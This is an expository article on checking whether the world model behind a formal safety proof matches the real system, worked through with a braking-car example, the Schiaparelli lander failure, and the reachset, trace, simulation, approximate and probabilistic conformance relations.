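# Checking that the world model behind a safety proof matches reality

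## What a safety proof assumes about the world

A safety proof is a mathematical argument that a system can never enter a state its designers want to exclude, such as two trains on the same stretch of track or a car inside an obstacle. Computer scientists laid the groundwork for such proofs in the 1960s, when the systems were programs. The method has since spread to machines that move through the physical world. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) lists applications to ground robots, railway systems and ACAS X, an aircraft collision avoidance system.

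Engineers can prove theorems about a mathematical description of how a machine, such as a train, and its surroundings can behave, but not about the real machine. This description is the world model, and the real machine in its real surroundings is the target system. A theorem proved about the world model carries over to the target system only if the two match in the respects that matter. Engineers can check the match in several ways, from comparing the model with recordings to watching for disagreement while the machine runs, but they first need to know what the proof assumed.

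### Model, requirement and proof

A safety proof needs a model, a requirement, and a chain of reasoning that connects them. Platzer writes the claim as P → [α]Q, where α is the model, P is a condition on the starting state, and Q is the requirement. The formula means that if P holds at the start, Q holds after every possible run of α. The proof uses fixed logical rules to reduce this formula to simpler ones until the remaining claims are easy to settle. Platzer's group uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that checks every step, so errors in the reasoning are unlikely.

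One of Platzer's examples is a ball released at height H. The claim that the ball never rises above H is false as first written, because the formula doesn't exclude a ball that starts with an upward throw. Platzer has to add that the ball starts at rest, that gravity pulls downward, and that the ball leaves the ground at the same speed at which it landed. Attempting the proof therefore exposes hidden assumptions, at least about quantities that occur in the formula. But the model has no variable for wind or for a hand that strikes the ball in flight, so a failed proof will never reveal that these were left out.

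### A car that must stop

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) when an obstacle comes into view 50 m ahead. The car cruises on until its controller reacts, and then it brakes. This is a hybrid system, which mixes continuous motion with discrete switches of mode. A common model for such a system is a hybrid automaton, which has a finite list of modes, each with its own equations of motion, and rules for switching between them. The car has two modes, cruising and braking. Let x be the distance it has covered since the obstacle came into view, v its speed, and x′ and v′ their rates of change.

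| Mode | Motion | End of the mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising | x′ = v, v′ = 0 | At any moment from 0 to 0.5 s |
| Braking | x′ = v, v′ anywhere from −8 to −6 m/s² | When v reaches 0 |

The model allows the switch to happen after any delay up to half a second and the braking to have any deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s², even one that varies during the stop. It assigns no probabilities to these possibilities. Leaving choices open in this way is called nondeterminism. Platzer gives two reasons for using it. Designers have limited knowledge of what others will do, such as when the car in front will brake, and a deliberately vague description of one's own controller is often easier to reason about than an exact one.

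A trace is the record over time of the car's measurable outputs during one run, here its position and speed. The model has infinitely many traces, so a proof cannot check them one by one. Engineers therefore often work with the reachable set, which contains every output the model can produce at a given moment for a given input and set of starting states. One second after the obstacle appears, the car in the model has travelled between 16 m (if it braked at once, as hard as possible) and 19.25 m (if it braked late and gently), and its speed is between 12 and 17 m/s. The model is safe if no reachable set at any moment contains a position of 50 m or more.

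The safety proof for this car is short. The car covers at most 20 × 0.5 = 10 m while cruising. During braking, the quantity x + v²/12 changes at the rate v(1 + v′/6). This rate is never positive because v′ is never above −6, so the quantity cannot grow. It is at most 10 + 400/12 = 43.3 when braking begins, and v²/12 cannot be negative, so x never exceeds 43.3 m. The car therefore stops with at least 6.7 m to spare.

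On a wet road where the brakes manage only 4 m/s², the car needs 10 + 400/8 = 60 m to stop with the longest delay, and it hits the obstacle at about 9 m/s (32 km/h). The proof contains no mistake, and a theorem prover would still accept it. The error is in the table's assumption that the car brakes at 6 m/s² or more.

A false entry does not always lead to a crash. If the car braked at 5.5 m/s², it would stop after at most 46.4 m, which is further than the model allows but short of the obstacle. The car would be safe, but the proof would no longer establish that.

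An engineer could lower the bound to 4 m/s² so that the model covers wet roads, but the proof would then fail at 20 m/s and hold only for speeds of about 18 m/s or less. Ice would require an even lower bound. *Report on Conformance Testing of Application Models* (Hartung, Hess and colleagues, 2017), which compares models of automated cars and a wind turbine with reference data, describes the same trade-off. It says that a good model contains as little uncertainty as possible while still explaining everything observed, and that the results hold "only relative to the model that was used".

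### Verification and validation

Engineers use verification to mean checking that a model meets its requirement, and validation to mean checking that the model fits the target system. Simulation specialists, however, often use verification to mean checking that a computer program correctly implements its model, and some hydrologists have used it to mean testing a fitted model on held-back data. AcqNotes' *Verification, Validation and Accreditation* quotes the US defence definition of validation, which is determining how accurately a model represents the real world "from the perspective of the intended uses". By that standard, the braking model may be valid for dry roads and invalid for wet ones.

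In *The Limits of Correctness*, Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) objected to the word "verification". He described a model that stands between a program and the world, and in whose terms people write both the program and its specification. A proof of correctness shows that the program agrees with the specification, but the program may still not do what its users wanted. For example, a program specified to split a number into two factors can answer 1 and 14 when given 14. Smith held that there was no theory of the relation between the model and the world. Formal conformance relations, which define when a property proved of a model also holds of the target system, have since filled part of that gap. Whether such a relation holds for a particular machine remains an empirical question.

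Smith's opening case was a false alarm on October 5, 1960, when the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated a large number of approaching Soviet missiles. Its radar had picked up reflections from the rising moon, which the designers had not foreseen. Nobody had proved the Thule system correct, so the case supports only the claim that a proof would not have helped, because the model left out the moon. Smith expected readers to object that more careful designers might have thought of the moon. He replied with the example of a refrigerator. Its specification can require an inside temperature between 3 and 6 degrees, but a customer may put a running toaster inside, turn the refrigerator upside down or unplug it, and no list of such conditions is ever complete.

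### The Schiaparelli landing

The loss of the European Space Agency's Mars lander Schiaparelli, on October 19, 2016, is much better documented than the Thule alarm. Tolker-Nielsen (2017), in *ExoMars 2016*, gives the findings of the inquiry board, which he chaired as the agency's inspector general. The engineers had no formal proof. Their only way to check the complete descent beforehand was a simulator that ran the whole landing many times under randomly varied conditions. It combined models of the atmosphere, the parachute, the sensors and the thrusters, and Tolker-Nielsen comments that one mistake in any of these models "can ruin everything". Like a proof, the simulations established results about a model of Mars, which might not hold on the real planet.

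Schiaparelli's parachute opened at about twice the speed of sound, and the lander began to swing about two and a half times a second. Its rotation exceeded the range of the sensor that measured it, and the sensor set a flag to signal this. While the flag was set, the software assumed the lander was rotating in one direction at the maximum measurable rate, though it was swinging back and forth. The software's estimate of the lander's orientation was therefore wrong by about 165 degrees, almost upside down.

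Nothing went visibly wrong until the radar altimeter came into use. The software computed height by multiplying the measured distance to the ground by the cosine of the estimated tilt. The estimated tilt was above 90 degrees, where the cosine is negative, so the computed height was below ground. According to ESA's *Schiaparelli landing investigation completed*, the software then released the parachute and fired the braking thrusters for 3 seconds instead of 30. The lander was still about 3.7 km up, and it fell for about 34 seconds before hitting the surface at roughly 150 m/s.

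Specialists who examined the flight software for the inquiry concluded that it "performed as expected". It had a sign error caused by an incomplete requirement, but tests after the flight showed that the error did not affect the outcome. Two assumptions about the world were wrong. The parachute model did not include the way the canopy pulses at supersonic speed, which the board's analysis found was enough on its own to explain the violent swing. The engineers also believed that the sensor's flag lasted 15 milliseconds, but nobody had measured this when they accepted the unit. If the flag had lasted 15 milliseconds, the landing would probably have succeeded, and the fault in the parachute model would probably never have been discovered.

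The inquiry also blamed weak management of subcontractors and a design that lacked basic plausibility checks, such as one that rejects a negative height. The swing was foreseeable. When NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory simulated the deployment with its own, more detailed parachute model, many of the runs exceeded the sensor's range. The team had cancelled a high-altitude drop test, but that test would not have helped because it would have taken place below the speed of sound, where the effect does not appear.

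### Why data can refute a model but not prove it

A passed drop test would have agreed with the parachute model without revealing its error. In *Model Validation* (1992), the control engineers Roy Smith and John Doyle made this limitation precise. Their models consist of a fixed part, an unknown disturbance w and an unknown perturbation Δ, which represents dynamics the modeller left out. Both w and Δ are bounded in size. Given a recorded input u and output y, they ask whether any w and Δ within the bounds make the model produce exactly y. If none do, the model cannot account for the recording, and the engineer should discard it or widen it. If some do, the model is consistent with that one experiment, but the actual disturbance and missing dynamics may have been different.

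A good model must meet this condition, but meeting it is never enough, because an experiment that nobody has run yet may still refute the model. Smith and Doyle concluded that "it is never possible to validate a model, only to invalidate it". An earlier version of their paper, from 1989, had the more accurate title *Model Invalidation*.

To apply the same test to the car, suppose we record only its stopping distance. A stop from 20 m/s in 30 m passes, because the model allows immediate braking at 6.7 m/s² or a quarter-second delay followed by braking at 8 m/s², and either would give that distance. A single 45 m stop from the same speed refutes the model, because no permitted combination of delay and braking gives that distance. A thousand stops on dry roads, all within 43.3 m, would match the model's predictions even though the car would need up to 60 m in the rain.

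Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, reached the same conclusion from the philosophy of science. They discussed groundwater and geochemical models, some of which were used to argue that nuclear waste sites were safe. Inferring that a model is true because its predictions came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent. If someone says he will stay at home if it rains, finding him at home does not prove that it is raining. One can demonstrate that a claim is true only in a closed system, such as pure mathematics. A model of a natural system is never closed, because it needs measured inputs and background assumptions that are uncertain.

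Oreskes and colleagues add that two errors can cancel out. Suppose a car's brakes manage only 4.8 m/s², but its controller happens to react instantly. The car stops after 41.7 m, well within what the model allows, and anyone who looks only at stopping distances will count the run as evidence for the model. Next time the controller takes half a second to react, which the model also allows, and the car needs 51.7 m. A full record of speed over time would have exposed the weak brakes on the first run. The engineers' choice of what to measure therefore determines which errors a recording can reveal.

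When a prediction fails, the fault may lie in the model or in one of the auxiliary assumptions behind the comparison. The 45 m stop, for example, might come from a speedometer that read too low. For reasons like this, several philosophers, including W. V. O. Quine and Thomas Kuhn, have questioned whether anyone can conclusively prove a hypothesis false. Oreskes and colleagues grant that scientists routinely adjust their models to save them, but maintain that proving a theory false is possible in principle, while proving one true is not.

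This argument applies to every general statement about nature, including those on which people safely build bridges, so it cannot by itself be used to distinguish a good model from a bad one. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found ecologists divided between those who thought validation essential and those who thought it impossible. They disagreed partly about what the word means. Oreskes and colleagues accept that a model gains support as it passes more tests and more varied ones, and people who take validation to mean accuracy sufficient for a stated purpose are asking for that kind of support. Oreskes and colleagues also cite evidence on forecasting that is harder to dismiss, a review of five cases in which researchers went back to models that had matched past data and compared the forecasts with what later happened. None of the five had predicted the future accurately, in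 several cases because the data used to fit the model covered too short a period to show the range of natural conditions.

A safety proof requires more of its model than most forecasts do, because its assumptions must hold in every run. If a proof assumes that a car's braking never falls below 6 m/s², the car could crash in a single run where braking is weaker.

AI safety proposals that rest on proof have the same problem. Platzer describes how to enclose a learning controller in a verified "safety sandbox", so that the safety guarantee does not depend on how the controller learned to act. The guarantee still depends on a model of the physical surroundings, because that model determines which actions count as safe. The proofs in proposals for guaranteed safe AI would rest on models of far larger domains than a road and a set of brakes, with many more assumptions that could be wrong.

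## Relations that let a proved property carry over to the real system

Before engineers can test whether a model matches the real system, they need an exact definition of "matches". A conformance relation provides one. If the relation holds and the model has a property of a certain class, the real system has that property too. Rausch and Oehlerking (2018), in *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process*, recommend the most permissive relation that still carries over the properties of interest, so that many models qualify.

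Conformance requires the model to allow everything the target system can do, but the model may also allow behaviour the system never shows. A property that holds for all behaviour the model allows therefore also holds for everything the system actually does.

*Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) defines three such relations, listed here from weakest to strictest.

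| Relation | What the model must reproduce | Example of a requirement that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every output of the target system, one moment at a time | The car never gets as far as 50 m |
| Trace conformance | Every complete trace of the target system | A car braking at v m/s stops within v²/12 further metres |
| Simulation conformance | Every complete trace, together with the internal states behind it | The brake discs stay below 600 °C (in a model that has their temperature as a state but not as an output) |

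### Reachset conformance

Y_t(S) denotes the reachable set of the target system S at time t, and Y_t(M) denotes that of the model M. Reachset conformance holds if Y_t(S) ⊆ Y_t(M) at every time t and for every input the model covers. This means the model can produce every output that the real system can produce at that time. If a model of a car covers only full braking, properties proved of the model do not carry over to gentle braking.

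The requirement that the car stop before the obstacle concerns only its position, so let position be the only output for now. After 2 s, the model car has travelled at least 24 m (if it braked at once at 8 m/s²) and at most 33.25 m (if it braked after half a second at 6 m/s²). On the wet road, the real car brakes at 4 m/s² after the same half-second delay and travels 20 × 2 − ½ × 4 × 1.5² = 35.5 m in that time. The model car cannot be at that position after 2 s, so this one measurement refutes reachset conformance.

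A sensor error of up to half a metre would not change the verdict, because the car would still have travelled at least 35 m. But one second into the same run, the car's measured position is 19.5 m and the model's limit is 19.25 m, so sensor error could explain the difference. In *Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (2016), Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues therefore accept a counterexample only if every output compatible with the measurement lies outside the reachable set.

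The timing of the measurement matters too. If the car on the wet road reacts instantly, it is at 32 m after 2 s, well inside the model's range. It leaves that range only after about 2.7 s and needs the full 50 m to stop, so a recording that ended at 2 s would not have shown that the model was wrong.

Braking too hard also breaks the relation. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² from the start is at 15.5 m after one second, but the model's minimum position at that time is 16 m. The car will stop long before the obstacle, but a car behind might run into it, and a proof that the two cars stay apart would rely on the model's lower limit. If the only danger is a fixed obstacle, engineers can use a looser version that Rausch and Oehlerking call weak reachset conformance. It ignores time and compares all the outputs that the system and the model can ever reach. The hard-braking car passes this check because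 the model car can reach any position from 0 to 43.3 m.

### Why safety properties need this relation

According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), every safety property of the model M carries over to the real system S if and only if reachset conformance holds between them. A safety property here consists of a set B_t of forbidden outputs for each moment t, and a system has the property if its reachable set never overlaps with B_t.

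If reachset conformance holds, Y_t(S) is a subset of Y_t(M). If the model is also safe, Y_t(M) and B_t have no element in common, so Y_t(S) and B_t have none either, and the system is safe. Roehm and colleagues proved this direction when they introduced the relation in 2016.

For the other direction, suppose that every safety property of M carries over to S. Let B_t be the complement of Y_t(M), the set of outputs that M cannot produce at time t. Avoiding B_t at time t is a safety property that M has by definition, so S has it too, which means Y_t(S) ⊆ Y_t(M). The same argument works for every time and every input, so reachset conformance holds.

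For the car at t = 2 s, the complement is all positions below 24 m or above 33.25 m. The model satisfies the safety property "after 2 s the car is between 24 and 33.25 m", but the car on the wet road does not.

The theorem concerns all safety properties together. A single property can hold for the real car even if reachset conformance fails. For instance, a car that brakes at 5.5 m/s² after the longest delay leaves the model's reachable sets but still stops in time. The forbidden set in the second half of the proof is also artificial, and few designers would write such a requirement. A weaker relation may therefore be enough for an engineer with one fixed requirement, but reachset conformance is necessary for an engineer who wants to keep using the model for whatever safety requirements come up later.

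For many models, no one can compute the reachable set exactly, so software computes a larger set that encloses it. This is safe in a safety proof, because if the larger set avoids the obstacle, so does the exact one. In a conformance check, however, the larger set can let a model pass when it should fail. Suppose the model's exact upper limit at 2 s is 33.25 m, but the software computes 36 m. The car on the wet road, at 35.5 m, now passes the check. If someone later uses more precise software to prove that the model car is never beyond 34 m at that moment, the result is correct for the model but false for the real car. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* therefore requires that the proof use the same algorithm as the conformance check, or one that encloses the reachable set even more loosely.

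### Trace conformance

Reachable sets show which outputs are possible at each moment, but not which outputs can follow one another. Lützow and colleagues illustrate this with a pendulum that initially hangs at rest, modeled in short time steps. A disturbance at the start shifts its angle to either a or −a at step 1. In their equations, gravity changes the pendulum's speed first and its angle one step later, so the angle at step 2 is the same as at step 1.

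The reachable set is {−a, a} at both steps. The sequence "a, then −a" stays in the reachable set at both steps, but the model cannot produce it, because the angle can be −a at step 2 only if it was −a at step 1.

Trace conformance rules out such sequences by requiring that, for every input, every trace of the target system also be a trace of the model. Rausch and Oehlerking point out that its definition differs from that of reachset conformance only in the order of two quantifiers. For each system trace, trace conformance requires a single model trace that agrees with it at all moments, whereas reachset conformance allows a different model trace at each moment. Trace conformance therefore implies reachset conformance. The two are equivalent if the model is deterministic, since it then has only one trace for each input.

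Suppose a car with slightly worn brakes reacts after 0.2 s and brakes at 5.8 m/s², a little less than the model allows.

| Time | Positions the model allows | Wet road (0.5 s delay, 4 m/s²) | Worn brakes (0.2 s delay, 5.8 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 16 to 19.25 m | 19.5 m | 18.1 m |
| 2 s | 24 to 33.25 m | 35.5 m | 30.6 m |
| 3 s | 25 to 41.25 m | 47.5 m | 37.3 m |
| 4 s | 25 to 43.3 m | Hit the obstacle at 3.3 s | 38.5 m (stopped) |

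The car with worn brakes stays within the model's range throughout the stop because its quick reaction makes up for the weaker braking. At 1 s it is level with a model car that began braking at 6 m/s² after 0.213 s, at 2 s with one that waited 0.230 s, and at 3 s with one that waited 0.247 s. But no single model trace matches it for the whole stop, since every model car brakes at 6 m/s² or more. The run is therefore compatible with reachset conformance but refutes trace conformance.

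This does not affect the stopping requirement. Whether a car has hit the obstacle depends on its position at one moment, and the proof covers each position the car reaches at the time it reaches it.

Requirements that connect one moment with another may not carry over. In the model, a car braking at speed v always stops within v²/12 further metres. After 2 s the car with worn brakes is moving at 9.56 m/s, so by this rule it should stop within 7.62 m, but it needs 7.88 m. A controller that used the rule mid-stop to check whether the car will halt before a line 7.7 m ahead would wrongly conclude that it will. The requirement that a braking car lose at least 6 m/s in every second until it stops would also fail.

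The verdict also depends on which outputs the engineers record. If they record both speed and position, the reachable set contains pairs of values. After 2 s, the car with worn brakes has slowed to 9.56 m/s and travelled 30.6 m. A model car at that speed must have travelled at least 30.9 m, because it brakes harder and so must have been going faster a moment earlier. The model can reach either value at 2 s but not both together, so with both outputs recorded, the run refutes reachset conformance too.

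Under trace conformance, every trace of the target system is also a trace of the model, so any property that holds for every trace of the model carries over. This includes any such property that can be written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for describing a single trace with words such as "always", "eventually" and "until".

Some statements about time also carry over under reachset conformance. In *STL Model Checking of Continuous and Hybrid Systems*, Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues defined a reachset temporal logic for statements that can be checked from the reachable sets alone. For example, "the car passes 20 m within 2 s" carries over because every position the model allows at 2 s is at least 24 m. This argument works only if there is a moment when all the traces meet the condition. If every pendulum in a model keeps swinging through its lowest point, but at different times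 in different traces, the reachable sets may also allow a pendulum that stays motionless at an angle, although no trace of the model does this.

### Simulation conformance

The state of a system is everything about its present condition that affects its future. The model car's state is its position, its speed and whether it is cruising or braking. Simulation conformance, as Lützow and colleagues define it, requires the model to reproduce every trace of the target system's states and outputs together. A single set of disturbances has to account for both, so matching the states in one run of the model and the outputs in another is not enough.

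Simulation conformance adds little for the simple car, because a complete record of the car's position also reveals its speed and mode. It matters when a model contains states that the outputs don't reveal. For example, a model that includes the temperature of the brake discs could reproduce every position trace of the real car and still have the wrong temperatures. A proved limit on the temperature would therefore carry over under simulation conformance but not under trace conformance.

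The older, more general definition of simulation lets the system and the model have different kinds of states. It requires a pairing between their states such that, from any pair, the model can match whatever the target system does next, with the same outputs, and the resulting states are also paired. Rausch and Oehlerking show how this differs from trace conformance with two models whose output moves in half-waves, either up or down. One model sets the direction of each half-wave when it begins, while the other sets it during the previous half-wave. The two have the same output traces. But in the middle of a half-wave, the first model can still take either direction next. The second model has no such state, so it does not simulate the first.

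Some requirements concern what a system is still able to do, such as "as long as the car is cruising, it is still able to stop in time". Computation tree logic is a formal language for such statements about branching futures. Simulation carries over only some of them, because the real system may have fewer options than the model, so the real car may be unable to stop even if the model car can. Carrying over all of them requires bisimulation, in which the system and the model can each match every step the other takes.

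Sensors usually can't measure all the states of a real machine, so most methods for checking a simulation relation compare two models. If engineers know the equations of both models, they can sometimes prove that one simulates the other. Rausch and Oehlerking found no method for proving trace or reachset conformance directly, but simulation implies both, so a proof of simulation establishes them too. Such proofs take considerable effort, which limits them to small, abstract models. Engineers can't prove any of these relations between a model and a physical machine, so they can only search for counterexamples.

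### Where the relations came from

Conformance testing began with systems whose behaviour is a sequence of separate events. *Test Generation with Inputs, Outputs, and Quiescence* (Tretmans, 1996) describes implementations that accept any input at any time and respond with outputs. Tretmans developed a relation called input-output conformance, which holds if, after any sequence of events in the specification, the implementation gives only outputs that the specification allows at that point. Silence, which he called quiescence, counts as an output. A ticket machine that takes the money and does nothing fails unless its specification allows silence there. Tretmans also gave an algorithm for generating tests from a specification and proved that the complete set of tests separates correct implementations from incorrect ones.

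Van Osch extended the idea to hybrid systems. *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (Mohaqeqi and Mousavi, 2016) restates his definition as two conditions. After any trace of the specification, the implementation's next output events must be among those the specification allows. Its continuous motion must also be allowed by the specification, for any input that the specification covers. Dang defined a similar relation for hybrid automata and called it trace conformance. Other researchers use names such as language inclusion, behavioural inclusion and refinement for much the same idea.

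In 2012 Althoff and Dolan used reachable sets to compare a simple model of a car with a detailed one, but they did not define the relation they were testing. Roehm and colleagues defined it in 2016. They argued that trace conformance is stricter than safety requires and tends to produce "very bloated and incomprehensible abstract models". In their example, the target system produces sine waves between −0.5 and 0.5, and the model produces only constant values between −1 and 1. None of the sine waves is a trace of the model, but the model is enough to prove that the system's output never exceeds 1.

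More recent results suggest that a stricter relation can require only slightly larger reachable sets. Lützow and colleagues widened models just enough to satisfy each relation on recorded runs. For a simulated quadrotor, the trace-conformant models had reachable sets about 1% larger in each dimension than the reachset-conformant ones, and reproduced 97% of new traces, while the reachset-conformant models reproduced none. Simulation-conformant models had sets about 67% larger. However, the quadrotor models had roughly the right equations of motion, with a mass and moment of inertia 5% too low. The constant-valued model of Roehm and colleagues would need new equations, because constants cannot produce a sine wave, however wide their range.

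*Model Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) surveys these relations and advises engineers on which to choose. In their draft from a year earlier, Rausch and Oehlerking recommend reachset conformance for testing safety properties, trace conformance for testing requirements that relate different points in time, and simulation relations for formal proofs about two models with known equations.

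Mohaqeqi and Mousavi object that exact agreement is impractical, since building and measuring a physical system always introduce small inaccuracies. A nondeterministic model can allow for these if its ranges are wide enough. The braking model, for example, allows any deceleration between 6 and 8 m/s². But a deterministic model predicts a single trace for each input, so all three relations fail if a real car deviates from that trace by even a millimetre. For such models, researchers have defined approximate relations that allow small differences in value and timing.

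## Allowing small differences in value and timing

Most engineers work with deterministic models. Abbas, Hoxha and colleagues (2014) note in *Conformance Testing as Falsification for Cyber-Physical Systems* that the common industrial design tools offer little support for nondeterminism, so engineers build a series of deterministic models, each more detailed than the last. Exact containment fails for such models, so Abbas and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no question with a distance. They run two systems from the same starting state with the same inputs and measure how far the outputs differ.

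Abbas and colleagues give three reasons to compare the machine's outputs with those of a trusted model instead of relying on testing the requirement directly on the machine. A component from another company may not allow a formal check, some requirements exist only in plain-language test plans, and nobody specifies everything a complex machine should do. If the machine's outputs stay close to the model's, they stay close in the unspecified respects too.

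### Why comparing at the same instant fails

Suppose a model ball leaves the ground at 10 m/s, a real ball leaves it at 9.9 m/s, and both bounce without losing speed. The real ball lands after 2.018 s and the model ball after 2.039 s. In the 0.02 s between the two landings, the real ball is rising at about 9.9 m/s while the model ball is still falling at about 9.8 m/s, so their velocities differ by 19.7 m/s. If the real ball starts at 9.99 m/s instead, this interval shrinks to 0.002 s, but the difference grows to almost 20 m/s. A check that allowed only for errors in value would need a velocity tolerance of 20 m/s, so it would accept almost any ball.

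Biemond, Heemels and colleagues call this the peaking phenomenon in *Distance function design and Lyapunov techniques for the stability of hybrid trajectories* (2015). In their example, a controller pushes a ball so that the time between its landings and those of a reference ball shrinks towards zero, but the peaks in the error remain. They instead measure the error with a distance that treats the states just before and just after a bounce as the same, so a ball hitting the ground at 10 m/s counts as identical to one leaving it at 10 m/s. To use this distance, engineers need the equation for the bounce, which they may not have for a real machine.

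The car has the same problem if engineers record its deceleration. If the brakes come on 0.05 s later than in the model, the measured and modelled decelerations differ by at least 6 m/s² for those 0.05 s, although the stopping distance is only 1 m longer.

### Closeness in time and value

Abbas and colleagues solve the problem by comparing slightly different moments. They call two recorded traces y and y′ (τ,ε)-close if two conditions hold:

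- For every sample of y, at time t, there is a sample of y′, at some time s, with |t − s| < τ and ‖y(t) − y′(s)‖ < ε.
- The same is true with y and y′ exchanged.

If the recordings show mode switches, the matching samples must also come after the same number of switches.

To find the smallest ε for a given τ, a program takes each sample of one trace, compares it with all samples of the other trace less than τ away in time, and notes the smallest difference in value. It does this for both traces, and ε is the largest of these differences. A larger τ allows each sample to be compared with more samples, so ε shrinks or stays the same. For the velocities of the two balls around the first bounce, ε is almost 20 m/s at τ = 0.01 s but only about 0.1 m/s at τ = 0.03 s.

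This definition ignores the order of events less than τ apart, unless engineers count mode switches. Suppose one gearbox shifts through gears 5, 4, 3 and 2 at intervals of 0.05 s, and another shifts through 5, 3, 4 and 2 at the same intervals. With τ = 0.1 s, every gear in one recording has an exact match within τ in the other, so the two recordings count as close however small ε is.

### The Skorokhod metric

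The Skorokhod metric, named after the mathematician Anatoliy Skorokhod, preserves order. It uses a retiming function r, which is continuous and strictly increasing and maps the time span of one trace onto that of the other. Such a function stretches some parts of a recording and compresses others, but never cuts or rearranges it. The distance between y and y′ is the smallest value that any choice of r can achieve, or approach, for

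max( sup |r(t) − t| , sup ‖y(t) − y′(r(t))‖ ),

where sup stands for the largest value over all moments t. The first term is the greatest shift in time, and the second is the greatest difference in value that remains after the shift. Because one number covers both, engineers first rescale time and value so that one unit of each is equally undesirable. For the car, they might treat 0.1 s as equivalent to 1 m.

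A retiming that maps 2.018 s to 2.039 s lines up the two balls' bounces and removes the peak. The two gearboxes, however, differ by at least one gear at some moment under every retiming. *Runtime Monitoring of Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems Without a Global Clock* (2026) also uses retiming functions, to check systems whose parts have no shared clock.

To compute the distance between two recordings, a program joins each recording's samples with straight lines and tests whether the distance is at most some value δ. It finds the pairs of moments, one from each recording, that are within δ of each other in both time and value. Then it looks for a path through these pairs that moves forward in both recordings from start to finish. If there is such a path, the distance is at most δ and the program tries a smaller value. Otherwise it tries a larger one. The time each test takes grows with the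 product of the two recordings' lengths, or only with their sum if the program compares only segments that are near each other in time. The real outputs may not follow straight lines between samples, so engineers must add an allowance for this error in each recording.

### Loosening a proved requirement

When a system is only close to its model, a proved requirement carries over in a weaker form. Suppose that for every run of the real car, some model trace is (τ,ε)-close to it with τ = 0.1 s and ε = 1 m. No position in the model exceeds 43.3 m, so the real car never gets beyond 44.3 m, which is short of the obstacle at 50 m. For example, a car that brakes at 5.85 m/s² after half a second stops at 44.2 m. This car fails exact containment, but it stays within 1 m of a model trace throughout.

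The timing tolerance does not affect this result, because the limit applies at every moment, but it does affect deadlines. Suppose the car must reach the 20 m mark to clear a tram crossing. In the model, even a car that immediately brakes at 8 m/s² reaches 21 m within 1.5 s. The real car therefore reaches 20 m within 1.6 s. That is soon enough if the tram arrives at 1.7 s, but if it arrives at 1.55 s, the proof no longer rules out a collision.

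Engineers can write such requirements in metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to linear temporal logic, and a program can then loosen them. *Formal property verification in a conformance testing framework* (Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos, 2014) gives rules for this, and *Logical Characterisation of Hybrid Conformance* (Gazda and Mousavi, 2020) derives tighter ones. For simple conditions on the output, the tighter rules relax every limit on a value by ε, extend "at some moment from a to b" by τ at each end, and shorten "at every moment from a to b" by τ at each end.

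| Proved of the model | Carries over to the real car (τ = 0.1 s, ε = 1 m) |
|---|---|
| Position is at most 43.3 m at every moment of the run | Position is at most 44.3 m at every moment of the run |
| Position is at least 21 m at some moment from 0 to 1.5 s | Position is at least 20 m at some moment from 0 to 1.6 s |
| Position is at least 16 m at every moment from 1 to 3 s | Position is at least 15 m at every moment from 1.1 to 2.9 s |

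The interval in the last row shrinks because the real car's position at 1.05 s may match the model's position at 0.95 s. The requirement does not cover 0.95 s, when the model car may have travelled only 15.4 m.

Closeness has two conditions. Every sample of the real trace must have a match in the model trace, so that "at every moment" requirements carry over from the model to the real system, and every sample of the model trace must have a match in the real trace, so that "at some moment" requirements carry over too.

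A time limit between two events loosens by 2τ, because one event may come early and the other late. For example, if τ is 0.1 s and the model car's brakes come on within 0.5 s of a warning light, the real car's brakes come on within 0.7 s. Time limits loosen in the same way under the Skorokhod metric. Because retiming keeps events in order, the requirement keeps its logical structure and only its numbers change.

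### Rules that loosen too much

The 2014 rules are safe to use, because every guarantee they carry over to the real system does hold there. But they weaken the guarantees more than necessary. In Gazda and Mousavi's restatement, the rules move the ends of each interval by 2τ instead of τ and then allow the condition to come true up to another 2τ late. For the tram crossing, they would guarantee only that the car reaches 20 m before 1.9 s.

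Gazda and Mousavi also showed that, under the 2014 rules, a system can satisfy the loosened form of every requirement its model satisfies without being close to the model. In a version of their counterexample for the car, τ is 0.1 s and a recorder samples the brake light five times, once every 0.099 s. In the model the light is on at 0.099 s and 0.198 s, and in the real car it is on only at 0.297 s. The model's first "on" sample is 0.198 s from the nearest one in the real car. This is more than τ, so the traces are not close. But it is less than 2τ, and the real car satisfies every requirement that the 2014 rules produce from those the model satisfies. Gazda and Mousavi describe an infinite class of such pairs of model and system.

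The tighter rules detect the difference. The model satisfies "the light is on at 0.099 s". The rules loosen this to "the light is on at some moment up to 0.199 s", which the real car fails. The same argument applies whenever a value in one trace has no match in the other. Checking many requirements loosened by the 2014 rules therefore does not show that the system is close to its model, so an engineer should measure the distance directly.

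### Comparing probabilities

A single unusual run, such as one with a strong gust of wind, can make ε large. For systems with random disturbances, *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wang, Zarei and colleagues, 2021) instead compares two systems' probabilities of meeting a requirement. The systems conform if these probabilities differ by less than a threshold c for every requirement in a chosen set.

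For the car, the set might contain the requirement "the car stops within d metres" for every value of d. The probability of meeting it rises with d, so together these requirements trace out the cumulative distribution of stopping distances. Checking infinitely many requirements then amounts to finding the largest gap between two curves. Wang and colleagues estimate this gap from recorded runs with an extension of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard way of telling whether two samples come from the same distribution. If n runs of one system and m of the other show a gap of λ, their confidence that the true gap is on the same side of c is at least about

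1 − 2 exp(−2(λ − c)² mn/(m + n)).

With 100 stops of each car, an observed gap of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.1, the confidence that the cars do not conform is about 96%. However, the formula assumes that engineers fix the number of runs in advance. The program that Wang and colleagues describe keeps adding runs until the formula gives the desired confidence, so the true confidence may be lower.

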